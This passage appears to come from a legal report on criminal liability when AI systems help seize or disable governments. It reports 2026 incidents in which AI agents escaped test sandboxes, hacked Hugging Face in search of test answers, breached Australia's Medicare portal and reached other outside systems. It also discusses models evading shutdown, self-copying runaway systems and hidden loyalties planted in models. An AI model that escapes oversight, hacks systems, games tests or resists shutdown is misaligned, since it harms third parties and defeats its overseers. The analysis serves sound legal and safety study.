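The court sentenced Bolsonaro to 27 years and three months. He has been under house arrest since March 2026, and in May his lawyers asked the court to annul the conviction. Even his allies think the request is unlikely to succeed, according to Estado de Minas' *Condenação de Bolsonaro completa um ano com STF em crise* (2026). A shorter sentence is more likely. Congress overrode a presidential veto to pass a law that stops judges from adding together the penalties for the two offences when someone commits them in the same context. Judges must instead take the heavier penalty and raise it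 by a sixth to a half, as The Rio Times' *Brazil Court Tests Law Cutting Coup Terms* (2026) explains.

Justice Alexandre de Moraes suspended the law the day after it took effect. When the Supreme Court began voting on its validity on December 4, 2026, he and one colleague voted to uphold it. Moraes reasoned that Congress had not abolished either crime, and that doing so would have been an unconstitutional amnesty, according to O Liberal's *Moraes a favor da Lei da Dosimetria*. Estimates of Bolsonaro's reduced term range from about 20 years (O Liberal's *No STF, Toffoli acompanha Moraes para validar a Lei da Dosimetria*, 2026) to about 22 (Último Segundo's *STF começa a julgar Lei da Dosimetria; entenda o impacto*, 2026). Voting was due to end on December 15.

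South Korea's article 87 punishes an uprising whose purpose is to exclude state power from the country's territory or to subvert the constitution. Article 91 defines subverting the constitution as either ending the operation of the constitution or statutes without due procedure, or using force to overthrow constitutional bodies or stop them from functioning. In the leading case, from 1997, the Supreme Court upheld the convictions of two former presidents, Chun Doo-hwan and Roh Tae-woo, for their seizure of power in 1979 and 1980. It held that an uprising can consist of threats as well as physical violence, provided that many people act together and disturb the peace of a region. It also held that extending martial law to the whole country was itself such a threat.

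South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on December 3, 2024. Armed soldiers and police blockaded the National Assembly, but lawmakers got through and voted within hours to end it. In February 2026 a Seoul court convicted him of leading an insurrection and sentenced him to life in prison. The judge found that he had conspired with his defence minister to subvert the constitutional order by sending troops to parliament, according to CNA's *Seoul court upholds ex-president Yoon's election conviction*. The appeal court is due to rule in January 2027, The Straits Times' *South Korea court reduces Yoon's jail sentence in North Korea drone case* reports. The same court has cut a separate sentence, for sending drones over North Korea to create a pretext for martial law, from 30 years to 23, and Yoon plans to appeal again.

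One of Yoon's prison sentences became final in July 2026, when South Korea's Supreme Court upheld a seven-year term for denying cabinet members their right to deliberate, falsifying the martial law proclamation and using presidential guards to resist arrest, according to the Los Angeles Times' *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (2026). The court also ruled that investigators had acted lawfully, which is likely to weaken his other appeals, according to The Korea Herald's *Supreme Court upholds Yoon's 7-year sentence for obstructing arrest* (2026).

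An appeal court found that Park Sung-jae, justice minister under former South Korean president Yoon Suk Yeol, played a key role in the insurrection even though he commanded no soldiers. He did so by calling in the official responsible for exit bans and asking how much room the prisons had. The court reduced his sentence from 25 years to nine because it acquitted him of other charges, according to The Korea Times' *Appeals court slashes ex-justice minister's sentence to 9 years over martial law* (2026). Administrative acts can therefore count as insurrection, at least when troops are carrying out the rest of the plan.

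In both countries, people also obstructed the president's plans. The heads of Brazil's army and air force refused to join Bolsonaro. When South Korea's Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in 2025, it credited citizens who resisted, and soldiers and police who carried out their orders half-heartedly. Ball's argument about officials who refuse unlawful orders applies here. Automated forces might have carried out the same orders fully, and automated guards might have let Yoon hold off the police indefinitely.

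### Taking power without violence

Neither trial tested whether the actions of software alone can count as the violence. In Brazil, prosecutors would have to argue that the company head's shutdown was itself a serious threat. They would have a better case if he had said that payments would resume only when officials obeyed him. The 1997 ruling would help South Korean prosecutors because it treats threats as enough, but it also describes many people acting together, and the company head had no human accomplices.

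An Australian offence might apply to someone who plants a hidden loyalty in an AI model long before he tries to take control of a government. Section 82.7 of the federal Criminal Code sets a maximum of 15 years in prison for making software in public infrastructure vulnerable to misuse with the intention of harming national security, immediately or in the future. Selling such a model to ministries and the armed forces arguably fits, even if nobody ever exploits the loyalty. Investigators would still have to find the loyalty and prove what the seller meant to do with it.

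The official used no violence, so he probably would not be guilty of insurrection in South Korea. Abuse of authority is a better charge. A South Korean official commits that offence by making a person do something they have no duty to do, or by obstructing a person's exercise of a right. The first part might not cover him because he used AI systems instead of staff, and software is not a person. The second part would still cover him because he obstructed voters' right to vote by striking them from the roll.

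### The cost of broader laws

A legislature could make the law cover THE COMPANY HEAD just by removing the requirement of force, but governments have used laws without that requirement against their critics. China's offence of subverting state power does not mention force, and in 2009 a Beijing court sentenced the writer Liu Xiaobo to 11 years in prison under its incitement clause.

Hong Kong's national security law of 2020 covers subversion by force "or other unlawful means". In 2024 a court there held that these other means need not involve force. The defendants had planned to win a majority in the legislature and veto budgets until the city's leader resigned. Judges sentenced 45 people, most of whom had pleaded guilty, to prison terms of up to ten years.

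Britain's 1848 Act has a similar history. According to the New Law Journal, Parliament passed it to silence the Chartists, who campaigned for working men to have the vote. The first person convicted under it was John Mitchel, an Irish newspaper editor who had urged rebellion in print. The Guardian later asked the courts to declare that the Act did not cover peaceful calls for a republic. In 2003 the House of Lords declined to rule, because nobody was prosecuting the newspaper, but Lord Steyn wrote that a ban on such journalism could not survive modern human rights law.

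Careful drafting can reduce this danger. Section 88 of the German code applies only to people who stop a public service or try to, so it does not cover someone who only writes against the government. A power workers' strike could stop such a service, but its leader would be guilty only if he also meant to support an attack on the state or its constitution. Brazil's code expressly exempts criticism, journalism and political demonstrations from its crimes against the democratic state.

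### An OpenAI agent in Australia's Medicare portal

Something like THE RUNAWAY SYSTEM has already happened across a national border, on a small scale. In June 2026, OpenAI was testing an unreleased model as an agent, without the usual safeguards of its public products, and had asked it to research medical spending. Early on June 19, Australian time, after failing to get non-public data from a national health institute, the agent turned to the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

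Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses documents tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed. The agent found a way, without a password, to make the server carry out instructions sent through its public page. It read parts of the portal's program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records or passwords, deleted anything or kept its access. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

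OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by August 12, after reviewing billions of test and training runs. OpenAI did not tell the Australian government until September 10, when it emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, keeps for tip-offs from the public. Staff there noticed the email a day and a half later, confirmed the flaw on September 15 and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office learned of the incident on September 19, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public on September 24. In the meantime, the agency's head of cybersecurity had written that he would ask OpenAI to agree not to publish anything without the government's consent.

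On October 6 Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to an Australian parliamentary inquiry. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that the chief executive, Sam Altman, had declined to appear. Kwon said the company had waited because it wanted more facts, and he agreed that the breach might never have come to light without its email. By then OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data, some of it non-public, from at least five federal and state government websites, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'* reports that monitoring added after the Medicare breach let the company report another hack, in New South Wales, within 48 hours.

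The Australian government has set up a taskforce and a forensic investigation, and has considered whether the hack broke Australian law. It is also weighing mandatory reporting of such incidents and plans AI safety legislation for 2027. The inquiry has led to an apology and promises of faster notice, but no charge or fine against OpenAI or its staff has been reported. Crimes against the state do not fit the case, because nobody at the company is known to have intended harm to Australia. Computer crime law is a more likely basis for a charge.

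### Jurisdiction and extradition

OpenAI's distance from Australia does not protect it, because international law lets a state punish conduct abroad that causes harm on its own territory. The classic authority is the Lotus case of 1927, which arose after a French steamer sank a Turkish ship on the high seas. The Permanent Court of International Justice allowed Turkey to try the French officer on watch, because the deaths had occurred on the Turkish ship. Australia's federal computer offences similarly apply when the result of the conduct occurs in Australia.

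States claim wider powers over attacks on their own existence. German law applies to high treason wherever it takes place, according to the copy of the code on Legislationline. South Korea's insurrection laws cover foreigners acting abroad, according to WIPO's copy of the *CRIMINAL ACT*. Section 88 of the German code is not on the list of crimes that German law covers anywhere, but prosecutors could still use it when the disrupted services are in Germany.

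A state with jurisdiction over a crime still cannot arrest a suspect in another country. It has to request extradition, usually under a treaty that requires the conduct to be a serious crime in both places. The request must also name a human whom prosecutors can charge, which is difficult when an AI agent acted without instructions. A company that does business in the prosecuting state is easier to reach, because a court there can fine it or seize its local assets.

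Most extradition treaties exclude political offences, and American courts treat treason and sedition as purely political. A foreign government that wanted the company head back from the United States would therefore have a better chance if it charged him with fraud or hacking. Alexandre Ramagem, a former head of Brazil's intelligence agency who was convicted with Bolsonaro, was still a fugitive in the United States a year after the verdict. Brazil's treaty with the United States bars extradition for political crimes. Even when an American court finds that a person can be extradited, the secretary of state makes the final decision, so a plotter who controlled the government sheltering him could have any request refused.

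### When a state answers for a company

Australia could also complain to the United States government, but it would probably have no claim over the Medicare breach. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, set out the main rules in 2001. A state is responsible for its own agencies, for companies it has empowered to exercise governmental authority, and for anyone acting on its instructions or under its direction or control. Regulating a company or buying its products does not by itself make a state responsible for what the company does.

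The legal standard for control is strict. In Nicaragua v. United States (1986), the International Court of Justice held that the United States was not responsible for everything the Contra rebels did, although it had financed, trained and armed them. Nicaragua would have had to show that the United States had effective control of the operations in which the abuses occurred. OpenAI was running its own test in June, and nothing suggests that the government directed it.

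A state can also be responsible for its own failure to act. In the Corfu Channel case (1949), British warships struck mines in Albanian waters, and the court held Albania responsible because it must have known about the mines and gave no warning. The court said that states must not knowingly let their territory be used to violate the rights of other states. Governments disagree about whether this duty is binding in cyberspace, and in 2015 the United Nations General Assembly endorsed a version of it only as a voluntary norm. Knowledge of the Medicare breach would be hard to prove, since OpenAI itself seems to have discovered it only in its later review. After several such incidents, though, a government that did nothing about its developers' agents would find it harder to claim that it didn't know.

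If the company head took power, responsibility could shift again. Under the 2001 rules, when an insurrectional movement becomes a country's new government, its earlier acts count as the state's own. One man with a model that obeys him might not qualify as a movement. If he did, foreign countries that his model had harmed during the takeover could claim taxpayer-funded compensation from the state he now controlled.

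## Who can be guilty: the developer, the company or the system

When an AI system disables part of a government, prosecutors have to find a person or company whose conduct and state of mind together amount to an offence. This is easiest when someone deliberately used the system to cause the damage. When nobody intended the harm, guilt usually depends on what particular people knew before they released the system, and sometimes on whether anyone died.

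### Crimes committed through software

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) uses an old English murder case to explain how a person can commit a crime through someone else. A man named Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple. She didn't know about the poison, ate part of the apple and gave the rest to their child, who died. The court convicted Saunders of murdering the child. His wife was an innocent agent, meaning a person who carries out a criminal act without the guilty mind the crime requires, and the law treated the act as his.

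Section 2(b) of the United States federal criminal code has a similar rule. Anyone who wilfully causes an act that would be a federal crime if he did it himself is as guilty as if he had. According to the drafters' notes, the rule covers an innocent "agent or instrumentality", which should include software. In United States v. Giles (1937), a bank teller hid deposit slips so that an unsuspecting bookkeeper would enter false figures in the bank's records. The Supreme Court upheld the teller's conviction for making the false entries.

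Replacing people with software therefore does not protect someone who gives criminal orders. THE OFFICIAL is as responsible for orders that AI systems obey as he would have been if his staff had obeyed them. A court would likewise treat THE COMPANY HEAD as having locked the officials out himself. But section 2(b) does not create a separate crime, and it cannot supply the second person a conspiracy requires.

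The rule also requires the defendant to have caused the act wilfully. In THE TRESPASSING AGENT, the builder asked for an explanation, not for changes to anybody's records. Krook analyses a similar case, in which a user tells an AI agent to make lots of money and it sets up an illegal pyramid scheme. He concludes that neither the user, the developer nor the agent would be guilty. He calls this a "responsibility gap", a term Andreas Matthias coined in 2004. Matthias argued that the maker of a learning machine cannot predict what it will do, and so lacks the control that usually justifies holding a manufacturer responsible.

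Krook considers whether the user, the AI agent, the developer and any human the agent hired would be liable in each of five such scenarios. Only one of the 20 answers is a clear yes, for a user who sets out to commit a crime. Ten depend on what the person knew or intended, or on negligence, and nine are no. This count exaggerates the gap in liability, because five of the nine concern the AI agent, whose immunity matters little if a human is guilty of the same crime.

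Krook's most original contribution concerns people hired by AI systems. A website called RentAHuman already lets AI agents post jobs for people. Suppose the system in THE RUNAWAY SYSTEM paid an electrician to disconnect the backup power at an emergency dispatch centre, and told him it was routine maintenance. He would be an innocent agent, like Saunders's wife, but software would be using him rather than a person. If he had known what the job was for, he could be guilty even though nobody can prosecute the software that hired him.

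### Risks that a developer knew about

For some crimes, recklessness is enough, and prosecutors do not have to prove that the defendant wanted the harm. Most of these crimes involve death or injury. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide for lawyers who advise AI companies, uses several older cases to work out how much a developer would have to know.

Three young women died in Indiana in 1978 when a van hit their Ford Pinto from behind and the car's fuel tank caught fire. Prosecutors charged Ford with reckless homicide, arguing that its executives knew the tank was dangerous and left it unfixed to save money. The jury acquitted the company. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber and instead charged the backup driver, who had been streaming a television show.

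Marjorie Knoller's two large dogs killed a neighbour in the hallway of her San Francisco apartment building. The dogs had already threatened people or other animals, or been out of control, about 30 times. Several people had warned Knoller, and she admitted she was not strong enough to hold the dogs, but she kept walking them without muzzles. California's Supreme Court held in 2007 that she could be guilty of murder if she knew she was endangering someone's life, and she eventually went to prison for murder.

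Knoller had been warned that these two dogs were dangerous, not just that dogs can bite. Just Security concludes that a developer would probably be reckless only if it received similarly specific and repeated warnings of serious harm and then decided not to use available safeguards. On this view, a company's general statement to investors that its models might resist shutdown would not be enough to convict its managers of recklessness.

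Developers know more than they used to about what their agents might do. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from an internal test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 700 agents took part. Slabe (2026) points out in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* that a human who did the same would have committed a series of crimes. Krook's analysis of the pyramid scheme assumes that the developer did not foresee what its agent would do. After the Hugging Face attack, a developer could hardly claim never to have imagined an agent hacking someone, but prosecutors would still have to show what its managers knew about the model they released.

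Managers might try to avoid liability by not finding out whether a system is dangerous. Courts call this wilful blindness and treat it as knowledge. The Supreme Court explained in Global-Tech v. SEB (2011) that a defendant is wilfully blind if he believes there is a high probability that a fact is true and deliberately avoids confirming it. A manager who cancelled all further shutdown tests because the last two had gone badly might meet that description, but one who never thought to run such tests would be careless rather than wilfully blind.

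### Helping with someone else's crime

A developer might also be guilty of aiding and abetting a customer's crime. In Rosemond v. United States (2014), the Supreme Court required both an act that furthers the crime and an intention to make it happen. A developer cannot be guilty of aiding and abetting something its system did unprompted, because in law nobody has committed a main offence for the developer to assist.

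When a customer commits a crime, the company's own guilt depends largely on whether it gave him special help. According to the indictment, staff at Backpage, a classified advertising website, edited explicit offers of sex for money out of adverts for prostitution and coached customers on how to get past the site's own moderators. In 2018 prosecutors charged seven people under a statute that requires an intention to promote the illegal business. Two executives pleaded guilty, and a jury convicted three more people, though not on every charge.

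FedEx delivered drugs for illegal online pharmacies. Prosecutors alleged that it kept doing so after repeated warnings from federal agencies and Congress. But FedEx had given the pharmacies the same service as its other customers. The Justice Department dropped the case four days into the trial. The judge had asked to hear from two drug enforcement agents who were in regular contact with FedEx and had never told it to stop shipping for any online pharmacy.

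The Supreme Court took a similar approach in a civil case, Twitter v. Taamneh (2023). Relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued social media companies for aiding the group. The Court held that letting terrorists use a service open to everyone did not amount to "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation" in the attack.

As in conspiracy law, a developer is not guilty just because it sells a general-purpose model knowing that some customers will misuse it. Its position would be closer to Backpage's if it removed a model's restrictions for a customer who had said he wanted to disable a parliament's communications. Prosecutors do not seem eager to bring borderline cases. In August 2025 Matthew Galeotti, then acting head of the Justice Department's criminal division, said that "merely writing code, without ill-intent, is not a crime". He was speaking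 about digital assets such as cryptocurrency, but he added that the law is "technology neutral". His remarks do not bind the courts or a later administration.

### Executives who did not know

Under the responsible corporate officer doctrine, an American executive can be guilty of an offence without knowing about it. In United States v. Dotterweich (1943), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of the head of a company that had shipped mislabelled drugs, although he had played no personal part in the shipment. In United States v. Park (1975), it upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president, who had left subordinates to deal with rats in a Baltimore warehouse where the company stored food. The Court held that an officer with the power to prevent or correct such violations has a duty to do so, but can defend himself by showing that he was powerless to do so.

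The approach in Park would suit AI well, because the offence was keeping food in insanitary conditions, and prosecutors did not need to prove that anyone in the company had a guilty mind. A statute could similarly make it an offence to release an AI system that copies itself to other people's computers, and hold the responsible executive accountable.

But the doctrine only helps enforce statutes of this kind, which mostly concern food, drugs and pollution. No federal statute yet creates such an offence for AI. The penalties are also light. Park's total fine was $250. Prison sentences are rare, although in 2016 an appeals court upheld three months each for two executives of an egg company after a salmonella outbreak. As Slabe notes, the Supreme Court presumes that prosecutors must prove fault when the penalty is severe, so Congress would struggle to use this doctrine to authorise long prison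 sentences.

### When a company is guilty

American law makes it fairly easy to convict a company of a crime committed by one of its employees. The rule comes from New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States (1909), in which the Supreme Court held a railway criminally liable because its assistant traffic manager had helped to pay illegal rebates to favoured customers. The employee must have acted within the scope of his job and intended, at least partly, to benefit the company. He does not have to be senior, and in United States v. Hilton Hotels (1972) an appeals court upheld the company's conviction even though the employee had disobeyed explicit instructions.

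English law is narrower, and traditionally counted only the acts of people who were the company's "controlling mind and will", which Krook says meant a small number of directors and senior managers. In Tesco v. Nattrass (1971), the House of Lords held that the manager of one supermarket in a large chain was too junior. In 2023 Parliament widened the test for economic crimes such as fraud. According to Slabe, a company's liability in England now depends on whether the person who acted was a senior manager acting within the scope of his authority.

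If a junior engineer lies to a ministry about a failed safety test so that his employer will win a contract, the company is probably guilty of fraud in the United States. In England it is not guilty under the senior-manager test unless someone much more senior also took part, although one of the newer offences of failing to prevent a crime might apply.

Neither rule works if only software did something wrong. Slabe points out that an AI system is not an employee, much less a senior manager. If everyone at the company was innocent, there is no guilty mind to attribute to the company.

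A company can sometimes be found to have known something even if no single employee knew all of it. In United States v. Bank of New England (1987), a bank had failed to report large cash withdrawals, and an appeals court allowed the jury to add together what different employees knew when deciding whether the bank knew it had to report them. This reasoning could help to convict an AI developer whose safety team knew a model was dangerous and whose sales team knew who was buying it. But courts have been much less willing to combine different employees' states of mind to find that a company intended something.

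Under Britain's Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007, a company can be guilty even if no individual is. It commits the offence if a gross breach of its duty of care causes a death, and the way its senior management ran its activities was a substantial part of that breach. The Act would not apply if an AI system destroyed a country's tax records without causing a death.

Australia's federal Criminal Code lets prosecutors prove a company's fault by showing that its culture encouraged or tolerated lawbreaking. An employee, officer or agent must still have committed the physical act. An AI agent is probably not an agent in this sense, so the provision might not have helped prosecutors against OpenAI after the Medicare breach.

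Krook is attracted to a related Australian idea called systems intentionality, under which a company's policies and working methods show its state of mind. The High Court of Australia considered something like this in a 2024 consumer protection case. A private college had removed two enrolment checks, although it knew this raised the risk of recruiters signing up unsuitable students. The court upheld a finding that the college had acted unconscionably. Krook thinks a developer with poor testing and weak safety standards could be reckless on the same reasoning, but he accepts that this would require changes to the criminal law.

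### Treating an AI system as an employee

Diamantis (2021), in *Algorithms Acting Badly*, proposes the more direct solution of treating a robot's conduct as a company's own, just as an employee's is. He uses the case of Wanda Holbrook, a worker at an American car plant who died in 2015 when a robot entered an area where it should not have been and crushed her head. Her husband sued five robotics companies, but he could not simply argue that one of them had killed her. He had to look for an earlier careless act that led to her death.

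In *Employed Algorithms* (2022), Diamantis argues that a company should be liable for criminal or civil harm caused by an algorithm it "employs", as if a human employee had done the same thing. A company employs an algorithm if it has substantial control over it and gets substantial benefits from it. One reason for the change is that the present rules reward automation. Diamantis's *The Extended Corporate Mind* (2020) warns that, unless the law adapts, companies will become harder to hold liable as they hand over more work to software.

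Prosecutors would still have to prove a guilty mind. Diamantis (2019) proposes that courts infer this from the pattern of harmful conduct. Under this equal-treatment approach, a company would have the same mental state whether its employees or its algorithms behaved in a given way.

This works best for repeated conduct, such as a bank's software rejecting thousands of loan applicants because of their race. Slabe doubts that prosecutors could easily prove such a pattern, because investigating how a frontier AI system behaves is complex and expensive. A government takeover might also happen only once, but a single incident can contain many steps. If a human employee had done everything that the agent did in THE TRESPASSING AGENT, a jury would easily infer that he knew he was breaking in.

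Slabe also objects that the proposal ignores how careful the company was. If the law treats the AI system's conduct as the company's, a developer with excellent safeguards is as guilty as one with none. American companies already face this problem with human employees, but they can choose and train people whose behaviour they broadly understand.

The requirement of control is a bigger difficulty for THE RUNAWAY SYSTEM. Once the system has copied itself to outside servers, its developer neither controls it nor benefits from what it does. Diamantis could reply that the company had control when it released the system, and that losing control should not be an excuse. Otherwise, the worse a company was at controlling its AI, the safer it would be from prosecution. This extension would be sensible, but it would hold the company responsible for the release more than for anything the system did as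 its "employee". In *Vicarious Liability for AI* (2023), Diamantis finds that most available ways of making one party answer for an algorithm's harms fail his criteria, though he is optimistic about finding a better one.

### Charging the system itself

On Christmas Day 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He had told a chatbot on the Replika app about his plan, and it had replied, "That's very wise." He later pleaded guilty to several offences, including one under the Treason Act 1842. Krook thinks that a human who had encouraged him in the same way would probably have been guilty as an accessory. Nobody could charge the chatbot, because it had no legal personality.

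Humans and companies have legal personality, the capacity to have rights and duties of their own. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) finds that AI systems are objects everywhere the law has ruled on the question. It also distinguishes companies, which the law creates as persons for convenience and can abolish, from humans, whom the law recognises as persons because of what they are. A legislature could give AI systems the kind of personality companies have without deciding whether they are conscious.

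It is much harder to see how the state would punish an AI system. Diamantis notes that algorithms have no bodies to jail and no money to pay fines. Krook adds that a court would have to decide what it was punishing. If it punished only the copy that committed the crime, the user could start again in a new chat. Banning the whole model would also remove millions of copies that had done nothing wrong. A system that can copy itself elsewhere might escape both penalties. A court order to delete or retrain a model could still stop it from causing more harm, whether or not the model is guilty.

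In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein argue that the law should start by giving AI systems rights. They are concerned with future systems that are at least as capable as humans, make long-term plans and have goals that their owners do not share. Under present law such a system would be property, and its owner would want to switch it off or reprogram it. The system would already expect this, so threatening to punish it would add little deterrence. Each side would have reason to disable the other first.

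This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off. Suppose, for illustration, that peace is worth 3 to each side and a fight is worth 1. Attacking a peaceful opponent is worth 4, and being attacked while peaceful is worth 0. Attacking is worth more whatever the other side does, because 4 is more than 3 and 1 is more than 0. Both sides therefore attack and get 1, although they could have had 3.

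Salib and Goldstein would let advanced AI systems make contracts, own property and sue people who wrong them. Humans might, for example, offer computing power in return for a cancer drug. If years of such trade raised the value of peace from 3 to 10, neither side would gain by attacking a peaceful partner. A side that expected an attack would still do better to fight, so in this simple version peace also depends on trust. Salib and Goldstein accept that a single contract between humans and AI systems not to destroy each other would be worthless, because nobody would be left to sue after a breach. They rely on many small bargains instead. They also think fines and other penalties could deter an AI system that owned property, because it would have something to lose.

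Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, thinks that most legal systems could make AI systems legal persons, but that none should do so now. One of his main worries is that personhood would help the systems' makers avoid blame. If a self-driving car were a legal person, its manufacturer could tell an injured pedestrian to sue the car, which might own nothing. This objection is weaker against Salib and Goldstein's proposal, because the systems they describe could earn money. But Chesterman also notes that legal sanctions depend on the state's ability to compel obedience. A system that could overpower a government would have little reason to fear its fines. Salib and Goldstein would answer that the system would still lose the benefits of trade, which is plausible only if humans can keep offering something it cannot take by force.

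A legislature can also set standards for what AI systems do without making them legal persons. In *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt (2026) argues that AI agents become subjects of law in practice once they act in the world, because their behaviour either complies with the law or does not, whatever their legal status. He notes that AI statutes in California and New York already refer to models doing things that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did them. A judge applying such a test does not need to decide whether the software has intentions in the way a person does, and the legal consequences fall on the company.

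Courts have long been able to act against objects to settle people's rights. In United States v. 422 Casks of Wine (1828), the casks were nominally the defendant. As Alexander and colleagues explain, such a case lets a court decide who gets the property when its owner is absent or unknown, and does not make the wine responsible for anything. Similarly, a court could order the seizure of a server that a runaway system was using without finding the system guilty.

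### Changing the facts of THE RUNAWAY SYSTEM

Suppose the system takes emergency dispatch offline, and a man dies of a heart attack because nobody answers his call. Prosecutors could then bring a manslaughter charge, but they would have to show that releasing the model caused his death, even though months passed in between and the system chose its own steps. The defence might argue that those choices broke the chain of causation. Usually only a free and deliberate human act or an extraordinary event does that, so the fact that software is not a person probably helps the prosecution. The company would have a better argument if a user had deliberately got round the model's safeguards. Krook would accept this argument only if the safeguards were strong and the user's method was sophisticated.

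If the company had received no warning, and had run every test its competitors ran and found nothing wrong, its managers would probably be innocent, because they could not have consciously ignored a risk they did not know about. Many states also punish criminal negligence, which covers people who should have noticed a serious risk, but careful testing would be a good defence. The company would be innocent too, because it had no guilty employee, and British corporate manslaughter law would not apply without a gross breach of duty. Diamantis's proposal might still make the company guilty. Without it, there is an accountability gap, because probably no one would be guilty, whereas a human who deliberately disabled emergency dispatch could face a homicide charge.

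In the original case, the managers had two written warnings that this model had evaded shutdown, which makes them look more like Knoller than like Uber's engineers. They would reply that two warnings are far fewer than 30 incidents, and that nobody told them the model might attack an emergency service. Prosecutors could answer that a developer relies on shutdown to stop whatever else goes wrong, so losing it makes every other danger worse. A jury could convict, but Ford's acquittal is a reason to doubt that it would.

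If a manager is guilty of manslaughter, his American employer probably is too, because he released the model to meet the company's launch date. The case is harder if the managers who approved the release never read the warnings. A court might add together what different employees knew and find that the company knew about the danger. It would be much less likely to find that the company consciously disregarded the danger if no employee had.

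Now suppose that a manager also switched off a control that stopped the model from copying itself, because the control was slowing down the launch. This would be the strongest case for recklessness, because he acted deliberately, he knew what the control was for, and it would have prevented the harm. But he did not want the system to attack anyone. If he had switched off the control so that the system would attack, he would be responsible under section 2(b) for what it did, provided that its actions amounted to a federal crime.

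If nobody had died, even this manager might escape conviction for a serious offence. Most laws on recklessness protect people's lives and safety, and few protect a government's ability to collect taxes or keep court records. Pennsylvania has an unusually broad statute that punishes recklessly causing a catastrophe with up to ten years in prison. It lists explosions, floods and releases of poison gas, but also covers "any other means of causing potentially widespread injury or damage". The manager would argue that every listed example is physical, and that a court should not stretch the last phrase to cover software.

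## Computer crime law and AI agents

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 is the main federal law against hacking in the United States. It protects federal computers, bank computers and computers connected to the internet, and fills gaps in other criminal laws, as the Congressional Research Service's *Cybercrime* (2014) explains. In 2026, four American AI companies disclosed that their agents had broken into other organisations' computers. A person who did the same on purpose would probably have violated the Act, but no evidence has emerged that anyone at the companies intended the break-ins.

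### The break-ins of 2026

The best-documented break-in was at Hugging Face in July. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, and had deliberately left off some of the safeguards that its public products have. The agents escaped their test environment and searched other companies' computers for the answers to the test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one, and obtained a limited amount of private data. SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng* reports that Hugging Face said the agents had reached five customer datasets. The agents also used other people's accounts on four more online services, according to an earlier statement by OpenAI (2026).

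One agent wrote in its reasoning that its actions were "arguably unauthorized". If an employee had written that in a notebook, it would be a prosecutor's strongest evidence. OpenAI says no human directed the agents.

OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble, however. In late May, one team noticed an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet when it should not have been able to. On July 5, the security team began investigating an outage that agents had caused. The investigation's leaders did not realise that agents had been communicating with each other. The team closed off some of the agents' access, and the tests resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from OpenAI's own technical report that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

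METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, published a separate 91-page analysis. OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of July 7 to 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). A prosecutor would be at least as interested in May and June, because whether managers were reckless could depend on what they knew before the attack.

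OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own test records. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) reports that Anthropic found its models had entered the working systems of three organisations, two of which had not noticed. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left some test environments connected. *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026) reports that Meta blamed a similar error after one of its models hacked another company, and that Google later made a similar disclosure. In September, OpenAI also disclosed that its agents had probed United States government websites, according to the Associated Press.

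There may have been many more incidents. California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the company had admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). The state also alleges that OpenAI had made only 27 of these incidents public, SGGP reports. OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out for a problem that every major AI company has found.

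### What the Act punishes

Section 1030 of the federal criminal code contains the Act's offences, five of which matter most here. The rows on damage follow the U.S. Code (2014), and the penalties are for a first offence.

| Subsection | Conduct | State of mind | Maximum prison term |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (a)(2) | Entering a computer without authorization, or exceeding authorized access, and obtaining information | Intent to enter | 1 year, or 5 in aggravated cases |
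| (a)(3) | Entering a nonpublic federal government computer without authorization | Intent to enter | 1 year |
| (a)(5)(A) | Sending a program or command that causes unauthorized damage | Knowledge of the sending and intent to damage | 10 years, or life if the offender knowingly or recklessly causes a death |
| (a)(5)(B) | Entering a computer without authorization and damaging it | Intent to enter and recklessness about the damage | 5 years |
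| (a)(5)(C) | Entering a computer without authorization and causing damage and financial loss | Intent to enter | 1 year |

Subsection (a)(3) is the simplest. If a computer is exclusively for the federal government's use, prosecutors do not have to show that the intruder took or damaged anything. If the government shares the computer with others, the intrusion must also affect the government's use of it. An agent that only probes a public government website has probably not committed this offence.

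The damage offences differ mainly in what the defendant expected. Suppose a man breaks into a hospital's network to read his former wife's medical file, and the network crashes. If he sent a command meant to crash it, he is guilty under (a)(5)(A). If he ran software that he knew might well crash it, he is guilty under (a)(5)(B). If he had no idea that his software could crash it, he is still guilty under (a)(5)(C), provided the hospital lost money.

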